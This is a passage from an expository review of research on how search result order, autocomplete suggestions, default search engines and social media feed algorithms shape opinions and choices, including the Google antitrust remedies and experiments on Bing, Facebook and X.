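The café owner may not discount the results on street closures even if she notices that they all point one way. In the American online experiment, the 120 people who showed signs of noticing the slant shifted further than the rest, with an MP of 45.0% against 36.3%, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a visible slant as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better.

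Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether warnings would reduce the effect. They recruited 3,600 people, most of them Americans, on Mechanical Turk in the days before the 2015 British election, and used the same procedure with pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. A third got no alert. Another third saw a banner saying which candidate the ranking was biased towards or, in the neutral group, that it wasn't biased. The rest saw the banner and a label beside every result showing whom it favoured.

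| Alert | MP | Gain in percentage points | Showed signs of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 19.1 | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11.0 | 21.5% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 6.5 | 23.4% |

Without alerts, the effect was almost the same as the 37.1% in the earlier online experiment. One type of alert cut it by nearly half and the other by about two thirds. The labels seem to have worked partly by changing what people read, since clicks jumped at the 16th result, where the labels switched to the other candidate. Generic warnings may do less. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues on vaccine searches, in which a general caution about misleading information had little or no effect unless it came with clear facts.

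The paper reports that only alternating the results eliminated the effect, "in effect, with an equal-time rule". This is close to true by definition, because an alternating ranking favours no side that people could move towards.

Many people held these preferences loosely. With no alert, 26% of those who saw a slanted order gave a different vote after the search, compared with 23% of those who saw the neutral order. The slant barely increased the share of people who switched, but it changed the direction in which they switched. In the slanted group, 182 people moved towards the favoured candidate and 29 moved away, while the switches in the neutral group nearly balanced out.

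Among people who saw no alert, those who noticed the bias again shifted further than those who did not, with an MP of 67.9% against 36.8%. People were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, so this gap does not show that awareness makes people more suggestible. The way the researchers identified those who noticed may also explain some of the gap. Their list of phrases that counted as signs of noticing included "all negative" and "most of the articles were negative". Someone who found the articles about Cameron damning might use those words to complain about the ranking, or simply because the articles had convinced her. Among people who saw the banner, those who noticed the bias shifted somewhat less than the others (16.7% against 23.6%), and with labels added there was little difference.

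Epstein and colleagues advise treating their results as an upper bound on how much search rankings influence undecided voters who use search engines. They picked the most one-sided pages they could find, and most of their participants had no stake in British politics.

### Artificial intelligence, fracking and sexual orientation

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) applied the same method to three questions other than how to vote in a foreign election: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. All three experiments date from March 2016, long before most people had used a chatbot. The 1,137 participants all came from Mechanical Turk, and each had first said that they did not have strong beliefs about the topic.

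In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 246 people saw search results in a slanted order. The number who chose the view favoured by that order rose from 124 to 155, an increase of 25.0% (the MP), or 12.6 percentage points. The MP was 30.9% (14.7 points) for fracking and 17.8% (9.5 points) for sexual orientation. Epstein and Li didn't mask the slant, and between 29% and 50% of people noticed it.

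Participants also marked their position on a scale from −5 to 5. On artificial intelligence, the final average was 1.99 for people who saw favourable pages first, 1.03 for the control group and 0.18 for people who saw critical pages first. Each slanted group's average differed from the control group's by about 0.3 standard deviations. The group that saw critical pages first still slightly favoured the technology on average.

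Compared with the control group, seeing pro-fracking pages first shifted opinion more than seeing anti-fracking pages first, even though the raw change was larger in the anti-fracking group. People who saw anti-fracking pages first moved 1.76 points against fracking, while people who saw pro-fracking pages first moved 0.70 points in favour. But the control group, which saw a balanced mixture, also moved 0.73 points against fracking. After adjusting for that change, the effect was 1.03 points for the anti-fracking order and 1.43 for the pro-fracking order.

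Epstein and Li think the order of search results shifts opinions because people learn to trust whatever is at the top. In their view, this happens because most searches are for simple facts and the right answer almost always comes first. People then carry this trust over to questions with no single right answer. These three experiments do not test that explanation, and the results would also fit a simpler one, that people read what came first and believed it.

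### Order or exposure

Outside Epstein's group, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in a preregistered study, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021). They took people with mild views on five debated topics and showed them search results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of slant. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the ranking. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to move towards the view that dominated the results they had examined.

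This suggests that being first doesn't make an article more convincing. An article about lost trade would persuade the café owner because she read it and not the others. Order can still matter a lot if it determines what she opens, as it did on Kadoodle, where people had 30 results and spent most of their time on the first six. The exploratory finding is weaker evidence than the main one because people chose what to examine, and someone already moving towards a view may pick articles that support it.

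Epstein and Li include the study by Draws and colleagues in a list of 15 works that they say "partially or fully" replicated the search engine manipulation effect. That description is generous, because the slant of the ranking made no measurable difference in that experiment. Epstein is an author of eight of the 15 works, one of which is about people's willingness to disclose personal information. His group has found the effect repeatedly. For example, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which also tested answer boxes above the results, reports an MP of 44.1% for ordinary slanted results. Repeating a design in the same laboratory, with the same mock engine, helps rule out a fluke but not a flaw in the design.

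Participants in these experiments get two short descriptions, read for about five minutes, and then answer the same questions again, so they may repeat what they have just read or give the answer they think the researchers want. Epstein and Robertson concede that the shift might be temporary, since attitude changes in laboratories sometimes last only hours. They speculate that repeated exposure would make it stable and stronger, and a later paper from Epstein's group, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, argues that the effects of similar slants do add up. But a larger shift by the end of a series of exposures doesn't show that the shift would last for weeks after they stopped.

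People with firm opinions appear to be much harder to sway. Epstein and Li expected this and screened them out. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), Wu, Draws and colleagues recruited 203 people with opinions about atheism, school uniforms or intellectual property rights, and showed them either balanced or slanted results. Labels that marked each result as for, against or neutral led people to click on a wider range of views, but the researchers found no systematic change of opinion. A sample of that size could miss a small effect. The Indian experiment also suggests that firm opinions are harder to change, because participants there knew the candidates well and shifted their opinions much less than Americans judging Australian candidates.

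### Checking false news on real search engines

Experiments with mock search engines don't show what happens when people type their own queries into a real one. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues examined this in five experiments, reported in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (*Nature*, 2024). They asked people to judge whether recent news articles were true, and encouraged some of them to search online first, as media literacy courses commonly recommend.

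In the first experiment, people whom the researchers encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The researchers recorded the search results with a browser extension and found that the effect was concentrated among people who got low-quality results. People got such results more often when they used the article's own headline or web address as the query. A newly invented story may have no rebuttals yet, a gap researchers call a "data void", so a search for its distinctive wording mostly finds sites that repeat it. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles from low-quality sources.

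The searcher's choice of words and the lack of other coverage are enough to cause this, even if nobody at the search company favours the false story. But the experiments compare searching with not searching, so they can't show how much would change if the engine reordered the same results. They also measure whether people believe an article is accurate, which need not affect what they want or how they vote.

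### Search suggestions

Because the query matters so much, the suggestions that appear as someone types might influence them before they see any results. Epstein has argued that a company could help a candidate by withholding negative suggestions about that candidate but showing them for the opponent. Suppose the café owner types the name of a councillor who supports the closure. If "expenses scandal" is among the suggestions, she may well click it out of curiosity, but otherwise she may never think to search for it.

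Epstein (2017) reported early experiments at a psychology conference in *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* Each experiment had about 300 participants from across the United States and tested whether suggestions affect what people search for. The paper's explanation centres on negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good. Epstein wrote in ProMarket that a single negative suggestion draws 10 to 15 times as many clicks as a neutral or positive one. If a list had one negative suggestion and three neutral ones, and the negative one drew 12 times as many clicks as each neutral one, it would take 12 of every 15 clicks, or 80%, and removing it would send nearly all those people elsewhere.

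These are clicks on suggestions, and a person who clicks still has to read the results, find them convincing and change her mind. In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) nevertheless claim that manipulating suggestions can turn a 50/50 split among undecided people into a 90/10 split without their noticing. That would be an MP of 80%, higher than any of the five experiments of 2015 found for a whole sample, even though those experiments slanted the results themselves. Suggestions that work by steering people towards slanted results would not normally have a larger effect than the results do. They might if they led to pages far more one-sided than Kadoodle's, but the claim needs stronger support than the click counts provide.

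The 2018 paper was a conference white paper. Epstein and four colleagues released a longer study of the same effect as a preprint in August 2023. Epstein listed it as submitted for publication when he testified that December, and *Computers in Human Behavior* published a version in 2024.

Epstein showed the senators screenshots from the summer of 2016 as evidence that Google was suppressing negative suggestions for Clinton. Google said at the time that its system leaves out offensive or disparaging suggestions next to any person's name. Screenshots of one candidate's suggestions are consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would need to compare suggestions for many politicians from both parties and know how often people typed the missing phrases.

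## Defaults and choice screens

The café owner may never have chosen the search engine whose rankings and suggestions could influence her. When she types her question about street closures into her browser's address bar, the browser sends it to its default search engine, the one it uses unless she chooses another. The default is Google in Chrome, Google's browser, and Bing in Edge, Microsoft's browser.

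A user might keep a browser's default search engine because changing it takes effort, or because she never thinks about it. She might believe that the other engines are worse, even if she has never tried them. Or she might assume that the browser's maker chose a good engine for her.

All four reasons lead to the same behaviour until somebody intervenes, but an intervention can remove some of them and leave others. A choice screen, which makes users pick among options before going on, removes both the effort and the inattention. It does not correct a mistaken belief, so someone who wrongly thinks Bing is bad will still pick Google.

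| Why people keep the default | Response to a choice screen | Response to a paid trial of another engine, followed by a choice | Response to a changed default, with no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching takes effort | People who already prefer another engine move | Same as for the choice screen | People who only mildly dislike the new engine stay |
| They don't think about it | People who already prefer another engine move | Same as for the choice screen | Even people who strongly dislike the new engine stay until they think of it |
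| They underrate the alternative | Few move | Some keep the new engine | Some keep the new engine because they like it |
| They read the default as advice | Some move, if the screen recommends nothing | Some keep the new engine, if experience outweighs the advice | People stay because the new engine now looks recommended |

### Paying Google users to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested all three interventions in one experiment. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online panel of paid survey takers, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which engine they used for each search. The analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension for two months and met the other conditions, such as having one clear main engine at the start. About 96% of this group used Google.

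The experiment randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. The control group learned how to edit bookmarks, a task unrelated to search. The Active Choice group had to choose a default search engine and got instructions for setting it. The Switch Bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by doing at least 90% of their searches on Bing for two weeks, and then made the same active choice. The Default Change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Afterward, they were not told to switch back or asked which engine they wanted.

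| Group (Google users at the start) | People | Bing's share of searches while payment lasted | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | No payment | About 1% |
| Active Choice | 149 | No payment | 2.5% in the final week |
| Switch Bonus | 385 | 60% | 22% in the final week |
| Default Change | 136 | 73% | About 40% from the fourth week |

The shares include people who turned the money down, so the differences between groups are intention-to-treat effects. The Switch Bonus row excludes people whose Bing pages the researchers altered.

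Requiring Google users to choose a search engine barely changed which one they used. Bing's share of searches in the Active Choice group rose from 0.7% before the choice to 1.9% over the whole period after it. Evidently, few of these users had preferred Bing but stayed with Google through inattention or to avoid the effort of switching. Bing users responded more. Google's share of their searches rose from 3.8% to 18%, but the group had only 32 people.

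The paid trial had a much larger effect. Among people who accepted the offer and met its conditions, Bing still had 38% of searches in the week after they chose freely, and 35% in the last week of the study. Most of those who tried Bing went back to Google, but far more stayed than the Active Choice result would suggest. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), the average rating among people who accepted $10 rose by 0.53 from −1.43, or about 0.6 standard deviations, so on average they still thought Google was better.

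Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence that Google users had underrated Bing. In an exit survey of people who kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give more than one reason). But people can get used to a search engine without discovering that it is good. Some may also have stayed for the rewards Microsoft gives Bing users, worth up to $10 a month. Participants rated these rewards more highly after the trial, and people who answer surveys for money may care about them more than most.

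In the Default Change group, Bing's share fell from 73% to 50% after one week and 44% after two, then settled at about 40%. That was 18 percentage points higher than in the Switch Bonus group, whose members had agreed to use Bing for much longer. The most likely explanation is that only the Switch Bonus group had to choose again. When asked why they were still using Bing, 42% of the Default Change group said that they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep it.

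The experiment provides little evidence on whether people follow defaults because they see them as recommendations. Participants changed the setting themselves because a researcher paid them to, so they had no reason to think their browser's maker was recommending Bing.

### A worse ranking and few departures

For about half of the people in the $10 group, the extension also reversed the order of the ordinary results on every Bing page. They kept clicking near the top, so the results they clicked had an average original rank of 5.1, compared with 1.6 for people who saw the normal order. They also clicked the top result 15 percentage points less often and rated Bing's overall quality 0.37 points lower.

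Yet the reversal lowered Bing's later share by only an estimated 3.4 points. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 2, so either a moderate loss or no loss is possible. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing what people do when a ranking stays bad, since the swaps tested by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues were too short-lived to show it. If people notice that results have become worse and mostly stay anyway, the risk of losing them does little to restrain whoever ranks the results. But these people were paid to stay for the first two weeks, and bad results are easier to notice than slanted ones.

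### How removing the frictions would double Bing's share

To predict what would happen across the American desktop market, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of how people choose between Google and Bing. In simplified notation, the share of a browser's users who have left its default is

s = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never think about their search engine, q is how good people believe the alternative is compared with the default, and c is how hard it is to switch. S is the share of attentive people who would choose the alternative for a given q − c. S rises as the alternative looks better or switching gets easier.

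In the experiment, the Active Choice group shows what people pick given their current beliefs, the Switch Bonus group shows how experience changes q, and the Default Change group shows how many people never get round to switching back. The estimates put φ at 34% and the switching cost at less than half a cent per two weeks. The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after having tried it. Many people are so close to indifferent that this 21-cent difference changes their choice.

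Of 100 Chrome users with experience of Bing, the model predicts that 18 would choose it if they had to make an active choice. If they didn't have to choose and Google were the default, the 34 inattentive users would stay with Google, and 18% of the other 66, or about 12 people, would use Bing. If Bing were the default, the same 12 would choose it and the 34 inattentive users would stay with it, for a total of 46.

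| Scenario | Google's share | Bing's share | Change in value to users, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current market | 88.9% | 11.1% | None |
| Everyone chooses, beliefs unchanged | 89.1% | 10.9% | +$5.47 |
| Correct beliefs, inattention unchanged | 79.7% | 20.3% | +$0.32 |
| Everyone chooses, with correct beliefs | 75.8% | 24.2% | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | 12.4% | +$0.07 |
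| Bing as default on both browsers | 50.1% | 49.9% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as default for two weeks, then a choice screen on Chrome | 74.1% | 25.9% | +$0.06 |

Removing the frictions raises Bing's share from 11% to 24% and leaves Google with three quarters of the market. Most of the change comes from correcting beliefs. Making everyone choose without correcting their beliefs would slightly increase Google's share, because more Edge users would leave Bing than Chrome users would join it. Making Bing the default everywhere would move by far the most people, but many of them would be inattentive users left with an engine they like less, which causes the loss of $73 a year.

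The doubling depends on the strong assumption that two weeks of using Bing teach people everything they need to know about its quality and raise everyone's opinion of it by the same amount. This includes people who refused $25 to try Bing, whose reactions nobody observed. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 4 to 58 cents. The model also assumes that people judge their own default correctly, that Chrome and Edge users are equally inattentive, and that neither company responds by changing its product. The predicted shares barely change if the effect of the trial is treated as habit instead of learning.

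Three of the five economists used to work at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google on litigation, and Microsoft supplied Bing search data for the study.

### Choice screens on phones

The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching search engines may be harder on a phone. European regulators have required choice screens on Android phones since a 2018 decision against Google. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo that found the screens had small effects, which fits the Active Choice result.

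DuckDuckGo, a rival search company, had predicted a much larger effect. Its *Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%* reports a test in which 9,000 people in three countries used a proposed selection menu on their phones. Based on their choices, the company forecast that Google's mobile share would immediately fall by 20% in the United States, 22% in the United Kingdom and 16% in Australia. DuckDuckGo stood to gain from such a menu and had designed this one. Picking an unfamiliar search engine in a test is also a much smaller commitment than using it every day. A well-designed menu might still do better than the one regulators got, but neither the desktop experiment nor the forecast is enough to tell whether it would.

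*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment on search engine choice with fifteen conditions, six on desktop computers and nine on iPhones. Data collection was still under way when they wrote in September 2025. Some participants must change their search engine and keep the new one for at least a week. Others must change it but may change back at once, and others only have to select an engine, which can be the one they already use. Other groups read about DuckDuckGo or, on desktop, install an extension that makes it the default.

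On the iPhone, a small program can also show a choice screen with Google, Yahoo, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia. One version lists Google last and another leaves it out. If fewer people choose Google when it comes last, the order of the list affects their choice, and whoever sets that order has some of the influence the choice screen was supposed to remove. The version without Google tests how many people will take the trouble to get it back. In another iPhone condition, the program sets DuckDuckGo as the default itself, whereas the Bing study asked people to change the settings.

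Kandula and colleagues check in a second phase, after a delay, whether any change lasted, and in both phases they ask about the quality of the engines. If people rate the alternatives higher after using them, that would support the idea that Google benefits from people's inexperience with other engines. The results may not apply to every iPhone owner, though. According to the consent form for Princeton University's *Search Engine Engagement Study*, apparently the iPhone part of the project, participants had to use Safari with Google as their main engine and could not have the Google app installed. People with that app can easily return to Google whatever Safari's default is.

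### Default effects outside search

Researchers ran experiments on defaults in pensions, organ donation and green electricity long before the search cases. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and found an average effect of d = 0.68 in favour of the default. On a bell curve, that puts the average person in the default group above about 75% of the comparison group. The effects varied widely and tended to be larger where people could take the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. This gives some support to the explanation that people treat defaults as advice, which the Bing experiment could not provide.

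That average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing. Defaults are one type of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't alter the options or their prices. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and got an average d of 0.43. In a reply, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022), Maier and colleagues estimated how many weak results were missing and corrected for them, which lowered the average to about 0.04.

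Szaszi and colleagues objected, in a letter to the same journal, to summarising the effects of all nudges with one average. A reminder to take a pill and automatic enrolment in a pension are both called nudges but have little else in common. If some nudges work well and others do nothing, readers can't judge whether a particular one works from an average, whether that average is near zero or 0.43.

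The correction by Maier and colleagues also weakens the case for defaults less than its overall estimate of 0.04 suggests. They found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or reminders, but the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults. Neither 0.04 nor 0.68 is a reliable estimate of the typical default effect.

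The Bing experiment's result doesn't depend on how that dispute ends. Allcott and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data and recorded real searches, and the gap between the Default Change and control groups was almost 40 percentage points a month after the payment. Defaults can clearly keep people on a search engine, where the product is free and many users are nearly indifferent. The experiment is weaker evidence about defaults for things people watch closely, such as their mortgage.

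### What the court found and ordered

In August 2024 a federal court ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine. Google paid companies such as Apple, Samsung and Verizon $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) cites the trial court's findings that users rarely switch, and that many don't know that a default engine exists or that they can change it.

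In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) restated the finding that about half of all search queries in the United States went through defaults covered by the contracts. Another 20% came from copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves. Many of the queries that went through the defaults would have gone to Google anyway, so the 50% overstates the share of searches that Google gained by paying. In Dahl's terms, the power of the contracts depends on how much lower Google's share would have been without them. Mehta declined to calculate that difference, but he accepted that the contracts had contributed significantly to the monopoly and that Google had the best search engine.

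His remedies left paid defaults legal. He thought that a ban on payments might hurt phone makers and small browser developers, and that many would keep Google as their default anyway, giving Google the same traffic for less money. He also refused to order choice screens, because courts should avoid dictating product design and because nobody had shown that the screens increase competition among search engines. The field experiment supports at least the second of his reasons for refusing the screens.

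The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) limits Google's contracts for default placement to one year. Google can't make payment for one default depend on getting another, so Apple could use a different search engine in Safari's private mode and still be paid for making Google the default in normal mode. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its data on what people search for and click.

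Allcott and colleagues predict that data sharing of this kind would leave the market shares of Google and Bing almost unchanged. They estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise the rate at which people click Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, and that most Google users would never learn of the improvement. They call this analysis speculative, and it covers only Bing. Smaller engines might gain more, since each additional query improves an engine's results less than the one before.

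Google appealed the ruling, and the U.S. Department of Justice wants the appeals court to reconsider the ban on payments. As of October 2026, the court had not scheduled oral argument.

### Defaults for AI assistants

The judgment also applies to chatbots and AI assistants. Google may pay to make its Gemini assistant the default on a phone or in a browser, but the same one-year limit applies. Mehta included these products because he didn't want Google to extend its dominance in search to AI.

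When he wrote, preloading had not yet produced such dominance. Gemini came installed on some Android phones, but OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024 and Gemini 7%. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini roughly 140 million. Many people evidently sought out a chatbot that wasn't built into their phone, which suggests that defaults don't fully determine what people use. However, ChatGPT also had distribution deals and had reached the public first.

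*Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), by the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, claims that Google is now using default payments to dominate AI as it did search. Growth in Gemini's use could come from those payments, but it could also come from a better product or the convenience of having an assistant inside Gmail and Maps. To separate these explanations, someone would have to change the default assistant on randomly chosen phones and see who changes it back, as in the Bing experiment with search engines.

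### What a default controls

The Bing experiment is stronger evidence of the second face of power than a count of clicks. Some participants wanted an option once they had tried it, but probably would not have considered it otherwise. This is close to the evidence Bachrach and Baratz asked for, of a demand that people would have made if something had not kept it from arising. However, a demand for a different search engine is rather different from a political grievance.

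The experiment changed people's opinions of Bing. Allcott and colleagues didn't ask about elections or street closures, and there is no particular reason why changing engines should affect those views. Suppose a new default moves 400 out of 1,000 people in the café owner's town to another engine, and each of them searches once for the effects of closing a street. If both engines list the same articles in the same order, the new default doesn't change what anyone reads. If the new engine swaps the top two, the article that used to be first loses about 76 clicks, based on the earlier estimate of 19 percentage points. Whether any of those 76 people then think differently about the street depends on what the articles say.

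A default determines which system ranks the results or writes the answer for people who don't choose one. The social network X similarly makes its algorithmic feed the default. The company that sets a default gains control over people's options, even if nobody's opinion on a public question changes.

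## Feed ranking on social media

X, formerly Twitter, opens on an algorithmic feed unless the user picks the chronological one, which shows only posts from accounts she follows, newest first. For the algorithmic feed, a ranking program gathers posts from accounts she follows and accounts she doesn't, predicts how likely she is to react to each one, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms as choosing posts largely by how much engagement, such as views, clicks and watch time, each post is likely to generate.

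A simple version of the score multiplies the chance of each reaction by a weight w, which reflects how much the platform values that reaction, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 5. The café owner follows her local newspaper, and she has a 4% chance of liking its report on the street closure and a 0.2% chance of replying, so the report scores 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.05. A campaigner she doesn't follow has posted that the council wants to kill the high street. She is less likely to like that post (3%) but much more likely to reply (2%), if only to argue, so it scores 0.03 + 0.10, or 0.13, and ranks above the newspaper's report. On the chronological feed, she would see the report, but she would see the campaigner's post only if someone she follows shared it.

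Switching from one feed to the other therefore changes both which posts appear and their order, whereas the search experiments by Epstein and colleagues changed only the order of the results.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 United States election, Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and 16 other academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They moved some users to a chronological feed for about three months and left others on the usual algorithmic feed. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, appeared in *Science* in 2023. The samples were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news report from Princeton SPIA, Guess's own school.

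People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that politically like-minded sources accounted for 48.1% of Facebook content on the chronological feed and 53.7% on the algorithmic one. Sources on the other side accounted for 18.7% and 20.7%, respectively. With the chronological feed, uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds.

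At the end of the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in how polarized they were on the issues or in affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party compared with one's own. Knowledge of the election was about the same in both groups, and turnout was no different.

Other experiments in the same project also found no change in attitudes. In one, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Those people saw far less political news and knew less about current events, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, but their political opinions stayed the same. In another, researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that six weeks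 without political adverts had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of the candidates.

These results make it unlikely that any of the changes moved American opinion much within three months, but they don't rule out slower effects. People who lost the algorithmic feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, where other algorithms chose what they saw. Their friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could influence what those friends passed on. Politics is a small part of what most people see on Facebook, so even a large change in political content may only slightly change what a person reads overall.

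### Meta's emergency changes

During the experiment, after the November 2020 election, Meta made temporary "break-glass" changes to its algorithm, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues count 63 such changes in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) and point out that Guess and colleagues did not report them. The control group therefore did not see the feed Facebook users normally had.

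Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 on the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had cut that number by 24% for the whole experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). The algorithmic feed would still have had less untrustworthy content, but the gap would have been about 22% instead of 41%.

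That estimate is rough. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so changes made after the election could affect only about the last seven of its thirteen weeks. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy sources differently. But if election falsehoods surged that November, as they think possible, the measures may have suppressed more than 24%.

Their criticism concerns what people saw, and they have no data on attitudes. But it affects how to read the finding that attitudes stayed the same, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had made unusually cautious. The ordinary algorithm might have given a different result. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

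Meta had agreed to reject research questions only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and it could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Even when a study's research plan is registered, a platform can still affect the study by changing its product partway through.

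### Turning X's algorithm on

The Meta experiment took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start using one. They could run the experiment without X's help because, in 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following".

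The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic feed, which is the default, or the chronological one, regardless of which the person had used before. They paid participants $2.50 to stay on the assigned feed and answer a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 3,759 (76%) had started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 (24%) on the chronological one.

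This amounts to two experiments. Comparing people who switched from the chronological feed with those who stayed on it gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off. The table shows intention-to-treat effects, with the effect of turning the algorithm off in the last column.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Effect of turning it on, in points (95% interval) | Effect of turning it off |
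|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican issue priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
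| Followed a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. The sample there is three times as large, so the lack of an effect isn't due to having too few participants.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined the answers into indexes. Turning on the algorithm raised engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of all the policy and news attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who switched was more conservative than about 55% of those who didn't. Because this index combines many questions, its result is less likely to be due to chance than a result from a single question.

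Turning the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The estimated effect of turning it on was −0.004 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

### Issue priorities and opinions

The overall index combines agenda-setting effects with changes in opinion. The 4.7-point rise in Republican priorities is an agenda-setting effect. Participants ranked policy areas by importance, and those who got the algorithmic feed gave more weight to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, are opinions on particular people and events.

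The figure for priorities is the rise in people's average score, from 0.378 to 0.425. It doesn't mean that 4.7% of people changed their ranking. Each person was scored between 0 and 1, apparently in steps of a third. If each third stands for one issue, every seven people on the algorithmic feed named about one more Republican priority between them. On the researchers' index of conservative priorities, the effect was 0.11 standard deviations.

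This is better evidence of agenda-setting than McCombs and Shaw's correlation, because people were randomly assigned to feeds. But Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and account type, so their audit doesn't show whether the algorithmic feed had more posts about immigration or crime. People might also rank immigration higher because they have come to agree with conservatives about it, in which case the change in priorities would be partly a change of opinion.

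The opinion effects were similar in size. Participants said whether they thought the investigations of Trump were contrary to the rule of law, a danger to democracy, an attempt to stop his campaign or an attack on people like themselves. An index of their answers moved 0.08 s.d. The effect was concentrated in beliefs that few people held, which suggests that it came mainly from Trump's more loyal supporters. Attitudes to the war in Ukraine moved 0.12 s.d. towards the Kremlin's position.

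### What the two feeds contained

Gauthier and colleagues also paid participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. In the first survey, 784 people ran it, and in the second, 599 did. The language model Llama 3 then classified about 268,500 posts from each type of feed, and human annotators checked the classifications.

| Posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
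|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
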